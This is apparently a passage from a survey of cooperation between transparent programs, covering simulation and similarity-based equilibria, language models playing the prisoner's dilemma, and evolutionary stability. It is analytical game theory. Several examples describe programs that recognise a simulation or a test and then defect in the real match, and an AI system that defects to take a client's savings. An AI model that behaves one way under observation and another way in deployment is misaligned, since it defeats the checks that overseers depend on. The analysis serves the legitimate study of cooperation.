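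| ε | Average number of nested runs | Chance of cooperating | Payoff to each player | Loss to a constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 67% | 1.34 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 86% | 1.72 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 96% | 1.93 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 99% | 1.98 | 0.51 |

The programs do worse with a small ε because the outcome depends on more readings, and a single error changes every later move until another error reverses it. As ε approaches 0, each player's payoff falls to 1, the same long-run average that two error-prone tit-for-tat players get. Misreading hardly affects the equilibrium, since the limit on ε only drops from 2/3 to about 0.66.

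Without errors, players with enough computing time would choose a very small ε. Errors make a larger ε better, even when some opponents are defectors. If the error rate is 1%, one opponent in ten always defects and the rest submit the same grounded program, the best common value of ε is about 0.4.

### Three players

Suppose that, in a three-player game, each program simulates both of its opponents with probability 1 − ε and otherwise stops at once. Each run then starts 2(1 − ε) further runs on average, which is more than one if ε is below 1/2. Let f be the probability that all the runs started by one program eventually end. If the program simulates its opponents, both simulations have to end, so f = ε + (1 − ε)f². For ε below 1/2, the solution is f = ε/(1 − ε). At ε = 0.05, a program reaches a decision only about 5% of the time.

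A program could instead simulate one randomly chosen opponent. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) show in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that this is enough to sustain cooperation in a three-player prisoner's dilemma where defecting punishes everyone. This approach fails in games where the punisher must know who defected first.

In their example, with names added for the players, Bob and Carol each choose between giving all three players 3 and keeping 8 for themselves. Ann can leave things as they are, move 3 from Bob to Carol, or move 3 from Carol to Bob, none of which changes her own payoff. If everyone cooperates, each player gets 6. If Bob alone defects, he gets 11. Ann can punish him by taking 3 from him, and Carol can punish him by defecting too, which also lowers his payoff by 3. Either punishment alone leaves him with 8, which is still more than 6, so he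 is deterred only if both punish him, which leaves him with 5.

Suppose Ann's program runs Bob's with probability p and Carol's with probability q, and punishes whichever it finds defecting. If Bob defects and Carol's program always retaliates, Ann's program punishes Bob with probability p and Carol with probability q. Bob then loses 3 because of Carol and 3(p − q) on average because of Ann. He gains 5 by defecting, so p must exceed q by at least 2/3 to deter him. Deterring Carol in the same way requires q to exceed p by at least 2/3, so Ann's program cannot deter both. Punishing the other player, whom the simulation did not show defecting, fails for similar reasons.

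### Shared random numbers

Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program finds the first number below ε and uses its position in the sequence as the round number. Suppose ε is 0.05 and the sequence begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.03. The third number is the first below 0.05, so every program is in round 3.

A program in round 3 then runs all the programs, including itself, on shortened sequences. Without its first number, the sequence begins 0.31, 0.03 and puts the programs in round 2. Without its first two numbers, it begins with 0.03 and puts them in round 1, where they act without running anything. All the simulations therefore stop at the same number, however many players there are. The program gets the full history of the simulated game, so it can use a trigger strategy, which depends on more than the last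 move.

In the three-player example, Ann's program can now punish whoever defected first, while Bob's and Carol's cooperate until someone defects. If Bob instead submits a program that always defects, he earns 11 when the match is in round 1 and 5 when it is in a later round, for an average of 5 + 6ε. Cooperating earns him 6, so he gains nothing by defecting if ε is at most 1/6.

Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for these programs. If ε is small enough, players can reach in equilibrium any feasible payoffs that give each player strictly more than the others could hold her to. Feasible payoffs include those that require players to coordinate their moves through a shared random signal. The programs treat any use of private random numbers as a deviation they can punish.

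The number of runs still multiplies at each level, but most runs repeat the same calculation. If ε is small and the programs start every run afresh, they stop with probability 1, but their expected running time is infinite. Storing and reusing results makes it finite.

### Private random numbers

Without a shared source of randomness, each program can still pass its own random numbers to the programs it simulates. Each simulation then produces a move the other program might make, not necessarily the one it will make. Cooper and colleagues show that this is enough for a folk theorem if each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from the players' moves, although the players can no longer coordinate through a shared signal. The three-player example meets this condition, and cooperation survives there if ε is below 1/6. The running prisoner's dilemma example also meets it, since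 the cost and benefit of cooperating do not depend on the other player's move.

In other games, private random numbers may not be enough. Cooper and colleagues describe three pirates with 30 gold pieces, who get 10 each if all cooperate. A pirate who defects can get 14 and leave the cooperators with nothing. If two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9, whatever the third pirate does. With shared random numbers, the threat that two pirates will hire lawyers keeps all three cooperating.

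With private numbers, the first pirate can submit a program that defects for three quarters of random sequences. The program bases this choice on a number that stays in the sequence when the others shorten it, so a simulation shows defection either in every round or in none. Each of the other programs therefore detects the defection with probability at most 3/4. Their detections are independent, so both hire lawyers only 9/16 of the time. The first pirate earns 10.75 on average, more than the 10 from cooperating. If the others punish by defecting instead of hiring lawyers, she still earns about 10.66.

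Other simulation-based programs can do better in some games. In one example, Ann can keep 3 or entrust it to Bob, who receives 6 and either returns 4 or keeps it all. Bob's program always returns 4. Ann's program runs Bob's twice with independent random numbers and entrusts the money only if Bob's program returns 4 both times. With a single test run, Bob could gain by occasionally keeping everything, because his gain of 4 when he gets away with it outweighs his loss of 2 when he is caught. Two test runs nearly double his chance of being caught, so he can no longer gain.

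No such improvement lets the pirates cooperate if their programs learn about each other only by simulation and cannot punish by never halting. The depth of a program's simulations acts as its round number, and a program can detect a deviation only from a greater depth than the one where the deviation begins. Suppose the first pirate defects whenever her program's depth is at least t, where t is the largest number that her program's depth reaches with probability at least 3/4. To deter her, the second pirate's program must reach depth t + 1 with probability at least 3/4. The second pirate could then defect from that depth, so the first pirate's program would have to reach depth t + 2 with probability at least 3/4, which contradicts the definition of t. It is still not known exactly which payoffs simulation can achieve without shared random numbers.

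### When simulation costs something

If running another program lowers a player's payoff at all, two grounded programs are no longer in equilibrium. Either player could do better by submitting a program that always cooperates, which still earns 2 without running the other program. But if both players submitted such programs, either could gain by defecting.

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies the problem in a game where only one player can simulate the other. Alice considers letting a company's AI system manage her savings of $100,000. If the system cooperates, she and the company each gain $25,000. If it defects, she loses all her savings and the company gains $150,000. For $7,000, Alice can simulate the system first to find out what it will do.

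In the equilibrium with trust, the system defects with a 7% chance, and Alice trusts it without checking one time in six and simulates it the other five. Simulating saves Alice $100,000 if the system would defect, so at a 7% chance of defection it is worth exactly its $7,000 cost. Defecting earns the company $150,000 only if Alice trusts the system without checking, so on average it earns no more than cooperating. Alice gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000. In another equilibrium, the system would probably defect and Alice keeps her money in the bank.

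As long as this equilibrium exists, how often Alice simulates depends on what the company could gain by defecting, so a higher price does not make her simulate less often. The price changes only how often the system defects.

Their model would not sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because they assume that the simulating player makes her best move once she knows the other player's, and her best move is always to defect. The grounded program can sustain cooperation because its author commits it to copying the other program's move.

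The same balance appears in the running example if players choose among the grounded program, an unconditional cooperator and a constant defector. Suppose the grounded program carries a fee of 0.06 per match, and ε is small enough to ignore. The program saves a player 1 against a constant defector, so it is worth the fee when at least 6% of opponents are constant defectors. Defecting instead of cooperating unconditionally saves a player 1 in every match but loses her 3 if the opponent checks, so defecting and cooperating unconditionally are equally good when a third of opponents check. In the mixed equilibrium, a third of players submit the grounded program, 6% submit a constant defector and about 61% submit an unconditional cooperator. Each earns 1.82. A higher fee increases the share of constant defectors but leaves the share of grounded programs at a third.

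Kovařík and colleagues prove that if lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players, as long as simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount. Simulation can also harm both players. In one of their examples, two people could start a profitable business, but one of them would have to protect the profits with a password. If the other can simulate her choice of password, he will steal the money, so she refuses to start the business.

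They also assume that a simulation reveals the exact move, even if the simulated player chooses at random. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) considers simulations that reveal a player's mixed strategy. If Alice could simulate for free but learn only the probability of defection, the company could offer a system that defects just under a fifth of the time. Alice would still gain slightly by trusting it, but the company would take nearly all the benefit.

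Simulations, like proofs, are useful only if the program a player displays is the one that plays. The program must also be unable to tell a simulation from the real match. Suppose Bob's program recognises a simulation with probability r, cooperates when it does, and defects otherwise, including in the real match. Against a grounded program with ε = 0.05, he earns 3(0.05 + 0.95r) on average. If r is above about 0.65, this is more than the 2 he would earn by cooperating.

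## Cooperation when each side sees only part of how the other decides

Programs that prove things about each other or simulate each other need the other player's whole program. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that a single number can be enough for cooperation. Each player submits a policy to play one round of the prisoner's dilemma. The only information a policy receives about the other before it moves is a noisy measure of how different the two policies are.

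### A threshold for difference

Suppose the players may submit only threshold policies, which cooperate if the number they receive is at most some threshold and defect otherwise. Two such policies differ only in their thresholds, so the distance between the thresholds measures how different the policies are. Each policy receives this distance plus a random amount, drawn separately for each policy and uniformly between 0 and 1.

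If Ann and Bob both choose a threshold of 1, the distance is 0 and the noise never pushes the number above 1. Both policies always cooperate, and under the running payoffs each player earns 2. If Ann lowers her threshold to 0.9, the distance rises to 0.1. Bob's policy then receives a number above 1 a tenth of the time, and defects when it does. Ann's policy also receives larger numbers and has a stricter threshold, so it defects a fifth of the time. Ann saves 0.2 in costs but loses 0.3 in benefits.

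If Ann lowers her threshold by any amount up to 1/2, her losses and gains stay in the same proportion. At a threshold of 1/2, her policy defects every time while Bob's still cooperates half the time, so she earns 1.5. Lowering it further only makes Bob's policy cooperate less. Raising it above 1 doesn't help either, because her policy already cooperates every time and the greater distance makes Bob's defect more often. A threshold of 1 for both players is therefore an equilibrium.

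Whenever Ann makes her policy less cooperative, Bob's becomes less cooperative by half as much. The signal works like a similarity of 1/2, and it can sustain cooperation if the cost is at most half the benefit. As in other program games, though, Ann's choice of policy causes the change in Bob's move.

The players could also settle on any other common threshold between 0 and 1. At 0.3, for example, each policy cooperates 30% of the time and each player earns 0.6. If both thresholds are 0 or lower, both policies always defect, which is also an equilibrium.

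### Which noise does damage

Increasing the noise without changing the shape of its distribution does no harm in this game. If the random amount ranges from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, the players can multiply their thresholds by ten, and everything else stays the same.

The shape of the noise matters more. If the noise has no upper limit, no threshold guarantees cooperation, and full cooperation is no longer an equilibrium. Oesterheld and colleagues show that when the benefit is exactly twice the cost and the noise has a single peak, both players choose the same threshold in equilibrium, and that threshold is no higher than the peak. With normally distributed noise, the players' policies therefore cooperate at most half the time.

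Under the running payoffs, the same method gives a much better result. With normal noise, the common threshold can be up to about 1.71 standard deviations above the mean, where each policy cooperates about 96% of the time and each player earns 1.91. At that limit, Ann could lower her threshold by 0.8 standard deviations and be no worse off. Her own cooperation would fall by 42 percentage points and Bob's by only 14, because large random amounts are rare and the change would seldom affect what his policy does. If the common threshold were higher, she would gain by lowering hers.

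Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that players might manipulate the number to read 0, so that their policies look identical. Suppose this happens with probability m, whatever the true difference. A player who always defects, and whose policy would otherwise be too different to be accepted, then earns 3m on average against a policy with a threshold of 1. Full cooperation survives only if m is at most 2/3. If the number is always the same, it carries no information, and only the ordinary Nash equilibria remain.

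### Which outcomes a signal can support

The outcome also depends on how the signal measures difference. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, with the right measure, a signal can support every outcome that full transparency can. Their proof uses a measure that is 0 for one chosen pair of policies and 1 if either player submits anything else. This measure works like the exact-match program and allows the same lopsided outcomes.

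More natural measures rule out such outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma. The measure must treat the players symmetrically, and no policy may look more similar to a given policy than a copy of that policy does. A player must also be able to look as different as possible while playing any strategy. Under these conditions, if one equilibrium is at least as good for both players as every other, it gives them equal payoffs. Roughly, this is because a player with a lower payoff than her opponent could do better by submitting a copy of the opponent's policy.

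The theorem requires each player's payoff to be a sum of separate contributions from the two moves, as in the running example. Its conclusion can fail if cooperators also have to decide who gets the larger share of a bonus, or if one policy receives worse information. Suppose Bob's policy sometimes sees a large difference between two identical policies, while Ann's never does. Bob then benefits from being badly informed, because his policy defects more often and earns him more.

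### Learning to use the signal

Oesterheld and colleagues built a more complex version of the dilemma to test whether machine learning could find such equilibria. A move is a function with ten inputs and three outputs. One function counts as full cooperation and another as full defection, and the payoffs depend on how close the players' functions come to each. Each player gets −1 for mutual cooperation and −5 for mutual defection. Two neural networks took turns adjusting to each other, each in the direction that raised its own payoff.

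All 26 runs that started from random networks ended near mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26. A network gains from cooperating with similar policies only if the other network already responds to similarity, and a random network almost never does. The researchers therefore first trained each network to do well against copies of itself and against randomly generated networks. After this training, 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 runs was −2.77, slightly more than halfway from mutual defection to mutual cooperation.

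The prepared networks cooperated almost fully at first, but less as they adjusted to each other. Oesterheld and colleagues suspect that the networks sometimes cooperate with opponents that are too different from them, which lets those opponents gain by defecting. Learning to tell copies from random networks also does little to prepare a network to recognise a trained defector.

*Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) studies learning when players see each other's parameters in full. In its simplest model, each player chooses a number, and her probability of cooperating rises with her own number plus γ times the other player's. If both start near even odds of cooperating and one raises her number slightly, the other's probability of cooperating rises γ times as much as her own. Under the running payoffs, this raises her payoff if γ is above 1/3, so selfish learning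 then moves towards cooperation. This is the same threshold as for similarity.

This threshold applies only to small steps. Suppose γ is 1/2, the numbers can vary widely, and both players have chosen the highest one. A player who switches to the lowest number will almost certainly defect while the other still almost certainly cooperates, so she earns nearly 3. Full cooperation is an equilibrium only if γ is above about 1. Todorov and colleagues also let neural networks learn how strongly to respond to each other. Networks that started above the threshold reliably learned to cooperate, but those that started with no response did not.

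### A belief instead of a number

Duclaux and colleagues allow a richer kind of partial information. Both players choose from a fixed library of programs. Each program receives a belief about its opponent, which assigns a probability to every program in the library. The belief depends on the opponent's actual program but need not identify it.

A program such as DUPOC then needs a rule for acting on uncertain information. Duclaux and colleagues give each program a caution level α between 0 and 1. The program works out which members of the library it would cooperate with if it could identify them, adds up their probabilities, and cooperates if the total is at least α. With α = 0.5, it cooperates if there is at least an even chance that its opponent is one of these programs, and with α = 1, only if this is certain.

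Under this rule, an opponent can exploit DUPOC. Suppose DUPOC assigns 60% probability to facing an acceptable program, but its actual opponent always defects. With α = 0.5, DUPOC cooperates and earns −1. Its proofs are correct, but the programs they cover may not include its actual opponent.

### Deviations that leave no trace

Partial information is useless for cooperation if a player can change what her program does without changing the information the other program receives. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has undetectable deviations if, for any program she might submit and any belief it might receive, there is a replacement that makes whichever move she wants and gives the other program the same belief as before.

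If both players have undetectable deviations, the game provably returns to its ordinary Nash outcomes, at least when neither player chooses a program at random.

1. Take any equilibrium, and suppose Bob's program makes a certain move.
2. Let Ann replace her program with one that makes her best reply to that move but looks the same to Bob's program.
3. Bob's program receives the same belief, so it makes the same move. Ann now earns the most she can against it.
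4. Since Ann cannot gain by deviating from an equilibrium, her original program must already have been making a best reply. The same applies to Bob.

If Bob's program sees only how Ann's behaves in a fixed set of test cases, and Ann knows those cases in advance, she can submit a program that passes every test and defects in the actual match. Bob can do the same if Ann's program sees only his test results, so in the prisoner's dilemma both programs defect. As with simulations, the tests deter defection only if the program being tested can't tell them from the match.

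The condition is hard to meet because every program must have a lookalike that makes the other move, so a library of eight programs allows at most four different beliefs. The threshold game doesn't meet the condition, because Ann cannot make her policy defect more often without moving her threshold, which changes the numbers that Bob's policy receives. The condition also fails under full transparency, because no two programs look alike.

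### Eight programs in full view

Duclaux and colleagues measure the effect of transparency using eight programs and the running payoffs. Four are the unconditional cooperator, the constant defector, DUPOC and CUPOD. A tit-for-tat program makes the move its opponent would make against an unconditional cooperator. OBot cooperates only with the unconditional cooperator. DBot and EBot both exploit the unconditional cooperator and cooperate with most other programs.

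With full transparency, the game has three kinds of equilibrium. In the first, both programs always cooperate and each player earns 2. In the second, each player picks the unconditional cooperator half the time, OBot a third and EBot a sixth. On average, both programs cooperate in 11 of 18 matches and each player earns 1.5. In the third, both programs always defect.

Every fully cooperative equilibrium gives DUPOC a probability of at least 1/9. The remaining probability can go to the unconditional cooperator and the tit-for-tat program, but without enough DUPOC, other programs could exploit both. A constant defector earns 3 against an unconditional cooperator, so it would average more than the 2 earned from mutual cooperation if players chose the unconditional cooperator more than two thirds of the time. OBot exploits the tit-for-tat program in a similar way.

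Duclaux and colleagues then use replicator dynamics, in which a program's share of the population grows when it earns more than the average, to find which equilibrium a population reaches. They simulated 1,000 populations with random starting shares, and all reached full cooperation. DUPOC survived in every one, with a final share between 15% and 100%. In 955 populations, the unconditional cooperator and the tit-for-tat program survived alongside it. Once only these three remain, each earns 2 and their shares stop changing.

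The result changes little with the choice of library. Every population also reached full cooperation with a smaller library without CUPOD and with a larger one of twelve programs. With a library of ten, which added two "troll" programs, the share of populations reaching full cooperation fell to 97.5%. Each troll defects against one particular program and cooperates with all others. The one that targets DUPOC cooperates with a constant defector, so the defector earns 3 from it while DUPOC earns nothing. In 23 populations, defection was still complete when the simulation ended.

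The outcomes of two pairings in the main library, DUPOC against DBot and DUPOC against EBot, depend on the unresolved question of whether a short proof can show that another program's search fails. The figures above assume that it can't. If it can, both pairings end in mutual cooperation, and 959 of the 1,000 populations reach full cooperation. The other 41 remain at full defection until the simulation ends.

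### Sharp thresholds in transparency

Duclaux and colleagues vary how much the programs know by building beliefs that give more weight to programs similar to the actual opponent. With behavioural signals, two programs are similar if they make the same moves against most of the library. With syntactic signals, they are similar if their code has a similar structure. The transparency t is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a draw from the belief removes on average. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three bits of information, so t = 0.14 corresponds to about 0.4 bits.

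Full cooperation appears abruptly as t rises. At α = 0.5, it first becomes an equilibrium at t = 0.14 with behavioural signals and at t = 0.07 with syntactic ones. More cautious programs need more transparency. With behavioural signals, the threshold rises to 0.29 at α = 0.6 and 0.48 at α = 0.8. At α = 1, full cooperation requires full transparency with either kind of signal, because any less leaves some probability on unacceptable programs.

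Every simulated population reached full cooperation at or above the threshold, and none did below it. Most populations below the threshold ended in mutual defection, but those with behavioural signals cycled without settling in a few narrow ranges of low transparency.

According to a recalculation from the table of outcomes, at α = 0.5 and t = 0.14, a DUPOC facing another DUPOC receives a belief that gives about 31% to DUPOC, 14% to the tit-for-tat program and 5% to the unconditional cooperator. These are the three programs it accepts, and their total just passes 50%, so it cooperates. Against a constant defector, the total is only about 20%, so it defects.

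At α = 0.8, the tit-for-tat program is the first to sustain full cooperation as transparency t increases. Two copies of it accept each other well before t reaches 0.48, but a player could still gain by switching to DUPOC, because the tit-for-tat program would cooperate while DUPOC would be too unsure of its opponent to cooperate in return. At about t = 0.47, DUPOC assigns 80% probability to acceptable programs when it faces the tit-for-tat program, so it starts to cooperate and a player no longer gains by switching. Two DUPOCs cooperate with each other only when t is nearly 0.6.

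These thresholds depend as much on the caution rule as on the information. In both families of signals, the belief assigns the highest probability to the program the other player actually submitted whenever t is above 0, so a program could identify its opponent by selecting the most probable one. The programs in the library can't do this because they only compare a total with α. In the difference game, a policy receives a single noisy number, which usually isn't enough to determine exactly which policy it is playing against.

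The single thresholds also depend on the open question about proof lengths. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still emerges at high transparency, but after it first appears, it does not hold at every higher t.

### Similarity scores for language models

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Akash Kundu, Emanuel Tewolde and colleagues asked nine language models to play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. The prompt included a score for the model's similarity to the other player, which varied from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. At first, these scores weren't based on any measurement. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, eight of the nine models defected almost every time.

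DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. All six reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. DeepSeek, Kimi and Gemma switched abruptly, while Gemini and Grok changed over several steps.

The other three models behaved differently. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score, often arguing that it could not causally influence the other player. GPT-4o mixed cooperation and defection throughout, and cooperated more only slowly as the score rose. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at a score of 80%, in 70% of its answers, but went back to always defecting at higher scores.

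The researchers collected only ten answers for each setting. Seven cooperative answers out of ten are compatible with a true cooperation rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%, and ten defections out of ten do not rule out a rate of 20%. The large changes, such as Claude's drop from seven cooperative answers to none, are unlikely to be chance, but the exact shape of each model's curve is uncertain.

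The wording of the prompt also mattered. Some models cooperated much less when the score described how different the players were instead of how similar. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Models also cooperated less in a game with more than two players, where a contributor needs several others to do the same.

Kundu and colleagues had another language model classify the reasons the players wrote down. All the models gave weight to their own payoff, and few mentioned the welfare of both players. Superrational arguments became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of the written reasoning. This suggests that many models cooperated to raise their own payoff, though the written reasons may not be what produced their decisions.

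### Evidence and persuasion

A similarity score can lead a player to cooperate even if it contains no information about the other's decision. Kundu and colleagues also calculated scores by comparing the models' answers on existing tests, on subjects such as moral dilemmas, science and personality. How much the models cooperated depended little on which test was used, or on whether there was a test at all. Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that were random noise.

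Two models that cooperate whenever they see a high score can each earn 2 even if the scores are random. But if one player replaces her model with one that always defects, a random score doesn't change, so the other model still cooperates and she earns 3. Because either player can deviate undetected, the theorem of Duclaux and colleagues implies that random scores cannot support cooperation in equilibrium between people who choose which models to use.

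A score from a real test can have the same weakness. If the test covers only science questions, a player could submit a model that gives the same answers as before but defects in the prisoner's dilemma. To deter this, the score has to change when the model's decision in that game changes, as the distance between thresholds does in the difference game.

A score might also be good evidence that the other player will cooperate without being evidence that the two players are similar. A model that has data on how others react to high scores could predict from an 80% score that its opponent will probably cooperate. That is enough reason for a conditional cooperator to cooperate, but not for a superrational player, because the opponent is responding to the score and not to the superrational player's choice.

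Some evidence suggests that models respond to more than a label. Kundu and colleagues report that when Za, Panos and Cuheln (2026) told models whether the other player would reach the same conclusion, cooperation depended on whether the models expected to share the same reasoning, not on whether they were the same model. In their own experiments, Kundu and colleagues also let models judge their similarity by reading each other's answers and reasoning. This produced cooperation more consistently than similarity scores calculated in advance did, but the models systematically judged themselves to be very similar, so they may have overestimated how much their decisions were linked.

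Players can also infer similarity from past play. According to Kundu and colleagues, Meulemans and others (2026) tested this with language models that had access to a history of interactions when making their final decision. How much players can learn from such a history depends on the problems in it. On problems that divide players evenly, each agreement nearly doubles the odds that the other player is a counterpart, as in the ten-round game. But if 95% of players choose the same option on a problem, two unrelated players who choose independently will agree about 90% of the time. Even if counterparts agree 99% of the time, twenty agreements in a row on such problems raise the probability that the other player is a counterpart from 10% to only about 40%.

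## Whether populations of conditional cooperators resist invasion and error

A strategy can spread through a population without anyone reasoning about it, because players copy whoever earns the most or because those who earn the most leave the most offspring. In either case, conditional cooperators last only if newcomers with other strategies earn less than they do and their own mistakes don't lower their payoffs too much.

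### The invasion barrier

The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced evolutionarily stable strategies in 1972, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory*. Suppose nearly everyone in a population (the residents) uses strategy i and a few newcomers use strategy j. Let V(i, j) be the total payoff to a player who uses i against one who uses j. Almost every match is against a resident, so the newcomers do worse than the residents if V(i, i) is greater than V(j, i). If those payoffs are equal, only the rare matches against newcomers make a difference, and the newcomers do worse if V(i, j) is greater than V(j, j). Strategy i is evolutionarily stable if every other strategy does worse in one of these two ways.

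*Stability Concepts in Evolutionary Games* (Kuhn 2025) compares this definition with weaker ones. Axelrod's "collective stability" requires only that V(i, i) be at least V(j, i) for every j, the condition for a Nash equilibrium. Neutral stability lies in between. It allows newcomers to tie with the residents in both comparisons, so they may survive but have no advantage that would make them spread.

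The replicator equation describes how the shares change over time. If a share x of the population uses a strategy that earns f on average, and the population as a whole earns f̄, then

dx/dt = x(f − f̄).

Suppose a share x plays tit for tat, everyone else always defects, and δ is 0.9, so a match lasts ten rounds on average. Two tit-for-tat players earn 20 each. A tit-for-tat player loses 1 to a defector, who earns 3, and two defectors earn nothing. Tit for tat therefore averages 20x − (1 − x) = 21x − 1, and defection averages 3x. The difference is 18x − 1, and the equation becomes

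dx/dt = x(1 − x)(18x − 1).

Tit for tat grows if its share of the population is above 1/18, or about 5.6%, and shrinks if its share is below that. This threshold is the invasion barrier. In a population of 100, six tit-for-tat players would take over, but five would die out. The barrier is 1/(2(n − 1)) for n expected rounds, which is 50% for two rounds and about 0.5% for a hundred.

### Harmless variants

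Tit for tat and constant defection each resist a small invasion by the other, but neither is evolutionarily stable. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) argue in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* that no deterministic strategy is. Their result casts doubt on Axelrod's claim that reciprocal cooperation is stable once it has evolved.

Two players with the same strategy go through only one sequence of moves. In a population using that strategy, a variant that differs only after other sequences behaves identically and earns exactly as much. Unconditional cooperation is such a variant of tit for tat. All four payoffs in the definition of an evolutionarily stable strategy are then equal, so tit for tat fails to meet the strict inequality in the definition.

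A third strategy can break such a tie. In a population of tit-for-tat players, tit for two tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, earns the same as tit for tat. Suppose a few players instead use suspicious tit for tat, which defects in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Against them, a tit-for-tat player alternates between being exploited and retaliating, and earns about 8.9 at δ = 0.9. A player using tit for two tats doesn't retaliate against the first defection, so both players cooperate from the second round on, and the tolerant player earns 17. A few suspicious players are therefore enough to make tit for two tats spread.

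Drift is more dangerous, because unconditional cooperators can spread by chance among tit-for-tat players, and defectors do best once unconditional cooperators exceed 17/27 of the population. The same threshold applies among trigger players. Without selection, a strategy's expected share stays constant, so the strategy of a single unconditional cooperator among 99 tit-for-tat players has a 1 in 63 chance of reaching 63 players before it dies out.

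Defectors can't invade a tit-for-tat population directly, but they can once a neutral variant has spread in it. García and van Veelen call this an indirect invasion in *No strategy can win in the repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2018). Their earlier paper, *In and out of equilibrium I* (2016), proves that indirect invasions can lead out of every equilibrium, cooperative or not, if the continuation probability is large enough. Populations should therefore move back and forth between cooperation and defection.

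Constant defection is vulnerable in the same way. Suspicious tit for tat earns the same as constant defection among defectors, which is nothing, so it can spread by chance. Once it passes about 10% of the population, a newcomer who retaliates only after two defections in a row earns more than the residents, because she gets 17 from each suspicious player and loses 1.9 to each constant defector. In a population of 100, suspicious tit for tat needs to reach only 11 players to let cooperation in, while the neutral variant that lets defection in needs to reach 63.

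How often populations cooperate also depends on which new strategies appear. García and van Veelen argue that mutation matters more than how sophisticated the players are, because the instability remains however complex the strategies are. For example, a steady supply of defectors works against drift from tit for tat to unconditional cooperation. If 1% of players always defect, tit for tat earns 0.09 more per match than unconditional cooperation, because a tit-for-tat player loses 1 to a defector and an unconditional cooperator loses 10. Without defectors, the two strategies earn the same, so selection does not preserve retaliation.

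### Some strategies are harder to dislodge

Bendor and Swistak (1997), in *The Evolutionary Stability of Cooperation*, accept that part of Axelrod's account is false but defend his main intuition. They compare strategies by the smallest share of the population each needs to be stable under a standard evolutionary dynamic. Conditional cooperators who retaliate need the smallest share, and pure defectors need the largest. So although neither strategy is evolutionarily stable, this kind of cooperation is easier to reach and keep than pure defection.

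In long games, tit for tat needs a share of about one half to be sure of doing at least as well as newcomers who all use one strategy. A tit-for-tat player never falls more than 4 points behind her opponent, so she and a newcomer earn nearly the same average payoff per round, v, when they play each other, and v can't be above 2. The newcomers hardest to resist cooperate fully among themselves, earning 2 per round. If tit for tat has a share p, its players average 2p + v(1 − p) and the newcomers average vp + 2(1 − p). The difference is (2p − 1)(2 − v), so tit for tat does at least as well whenever p is at least 1/2.

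Constant defectors must make up at least 17/18 of the population to keep tit for tat from spreading in a ten-round game, and more than 99% in a hundred-round game. This high threshold explains why a population might spend more of its time cooperating than defecting, even though it never settles. Drift can still reduce the share of conditional cooperators below the level that keeps cooperation stable.

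### What mistakes do to tit for tat

The argument about harmless variants assumes that players never slip. Suppose instead that each move goes wrong with probability e and that both players see the moves actually made. Ann's move in round 1 then determines Bob's in round 2, which determines Ann's in round 3, and so on, with a chance e of reversal at each step. By round t the chain has reversed an even number of times with probability [1 + (1 − 2e)^t]/2, which is the probability that a given player cooperates in that round. Since each player earns twice that probability, her expected payoff in round t is

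1 + (1 − 2e)^t.

With errors in 1% of moves, the expected payoff to each of two tit-for-tat players is 1.98 in round 1, about 1.5 in round 34 and 1.13 in round 100. The payoff falls only gradually toward its long-run average of 1, so errors lower the average payoff much less in short games. At δ = 0.9, the players still average 1.83 per round.

Mistakes also give unconditional cooperators an advantage among tit-for-tat players. An unconditional cooperator doesn't retaliate after an accidental defection, so the two players avoid a cycle of retaliation. In a long game with 1% errors, she averages 1.95 per round against tit for tat, nearly double what tit-for-tat players get from each other. With errors, unconditional cooperation therefore spreads through selection rather than chance, and defectors can then invade.

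### Generosity

A tit-for-tat player could avoid feuds by sometimes letting a defection pass. Suppose she always cooperates after cooperation, and cooperates with probability g after a defection. Her opponent gives up 1 by cooperating, but raises the chance that she cooperates in the next round by 1 − g, which is worth 3δ(1 − g). Cooperating is therefore at least as good as defecting if

g ≤ 1 − 1/(3δ).

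The limit on the probability of forgiving a defection is 2/3 in very long games and 17/27 at δ = 0.9. The largest safe share of unconditional cooperators at δ = 0.9 is also 17/27, because a constant defector gains as much from players who all forgive with probability g as from a population in which a share g always cooperates and the rest play tit for tat.

Even a little generosity recovers most of the payoff lost to errors. The table shows the long-run average payoff per round when 1% of moves go wrong, and the share of the population that generous players need to outgrow constant defectors.

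| Probability of forgiving | Payoff to each of two generous players | Constant defector's payoff against one | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 1% |
| 10% | 1.83 | 0.34 | 7% |
| 1/3 | 1.94 | 1.02 | 27% |
| 2/3 | 1.97 | 1.99 | impossible |

Errors lower the limit to about 0.66, so the last row lies just past it. Raising the forgiveness rate from 10% to 1/3 adds only 0.11 to the payoff of a pair of generous players but nearly quadruples the share of the population they need. A population facing defectors should therefore forgive rarely, unless errors are common.

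Unconditional cooperators can still spread among generous players. When generosity is below the limit, each act of cooperation toward a generous player gains more than it loses, so someone who always cooperates earns slightly more than the generous players do. Exactly at the limit, all strategies earn the same against a generous player, so constant defectors can also spread by random drift.

### Win-stay, lose-shift

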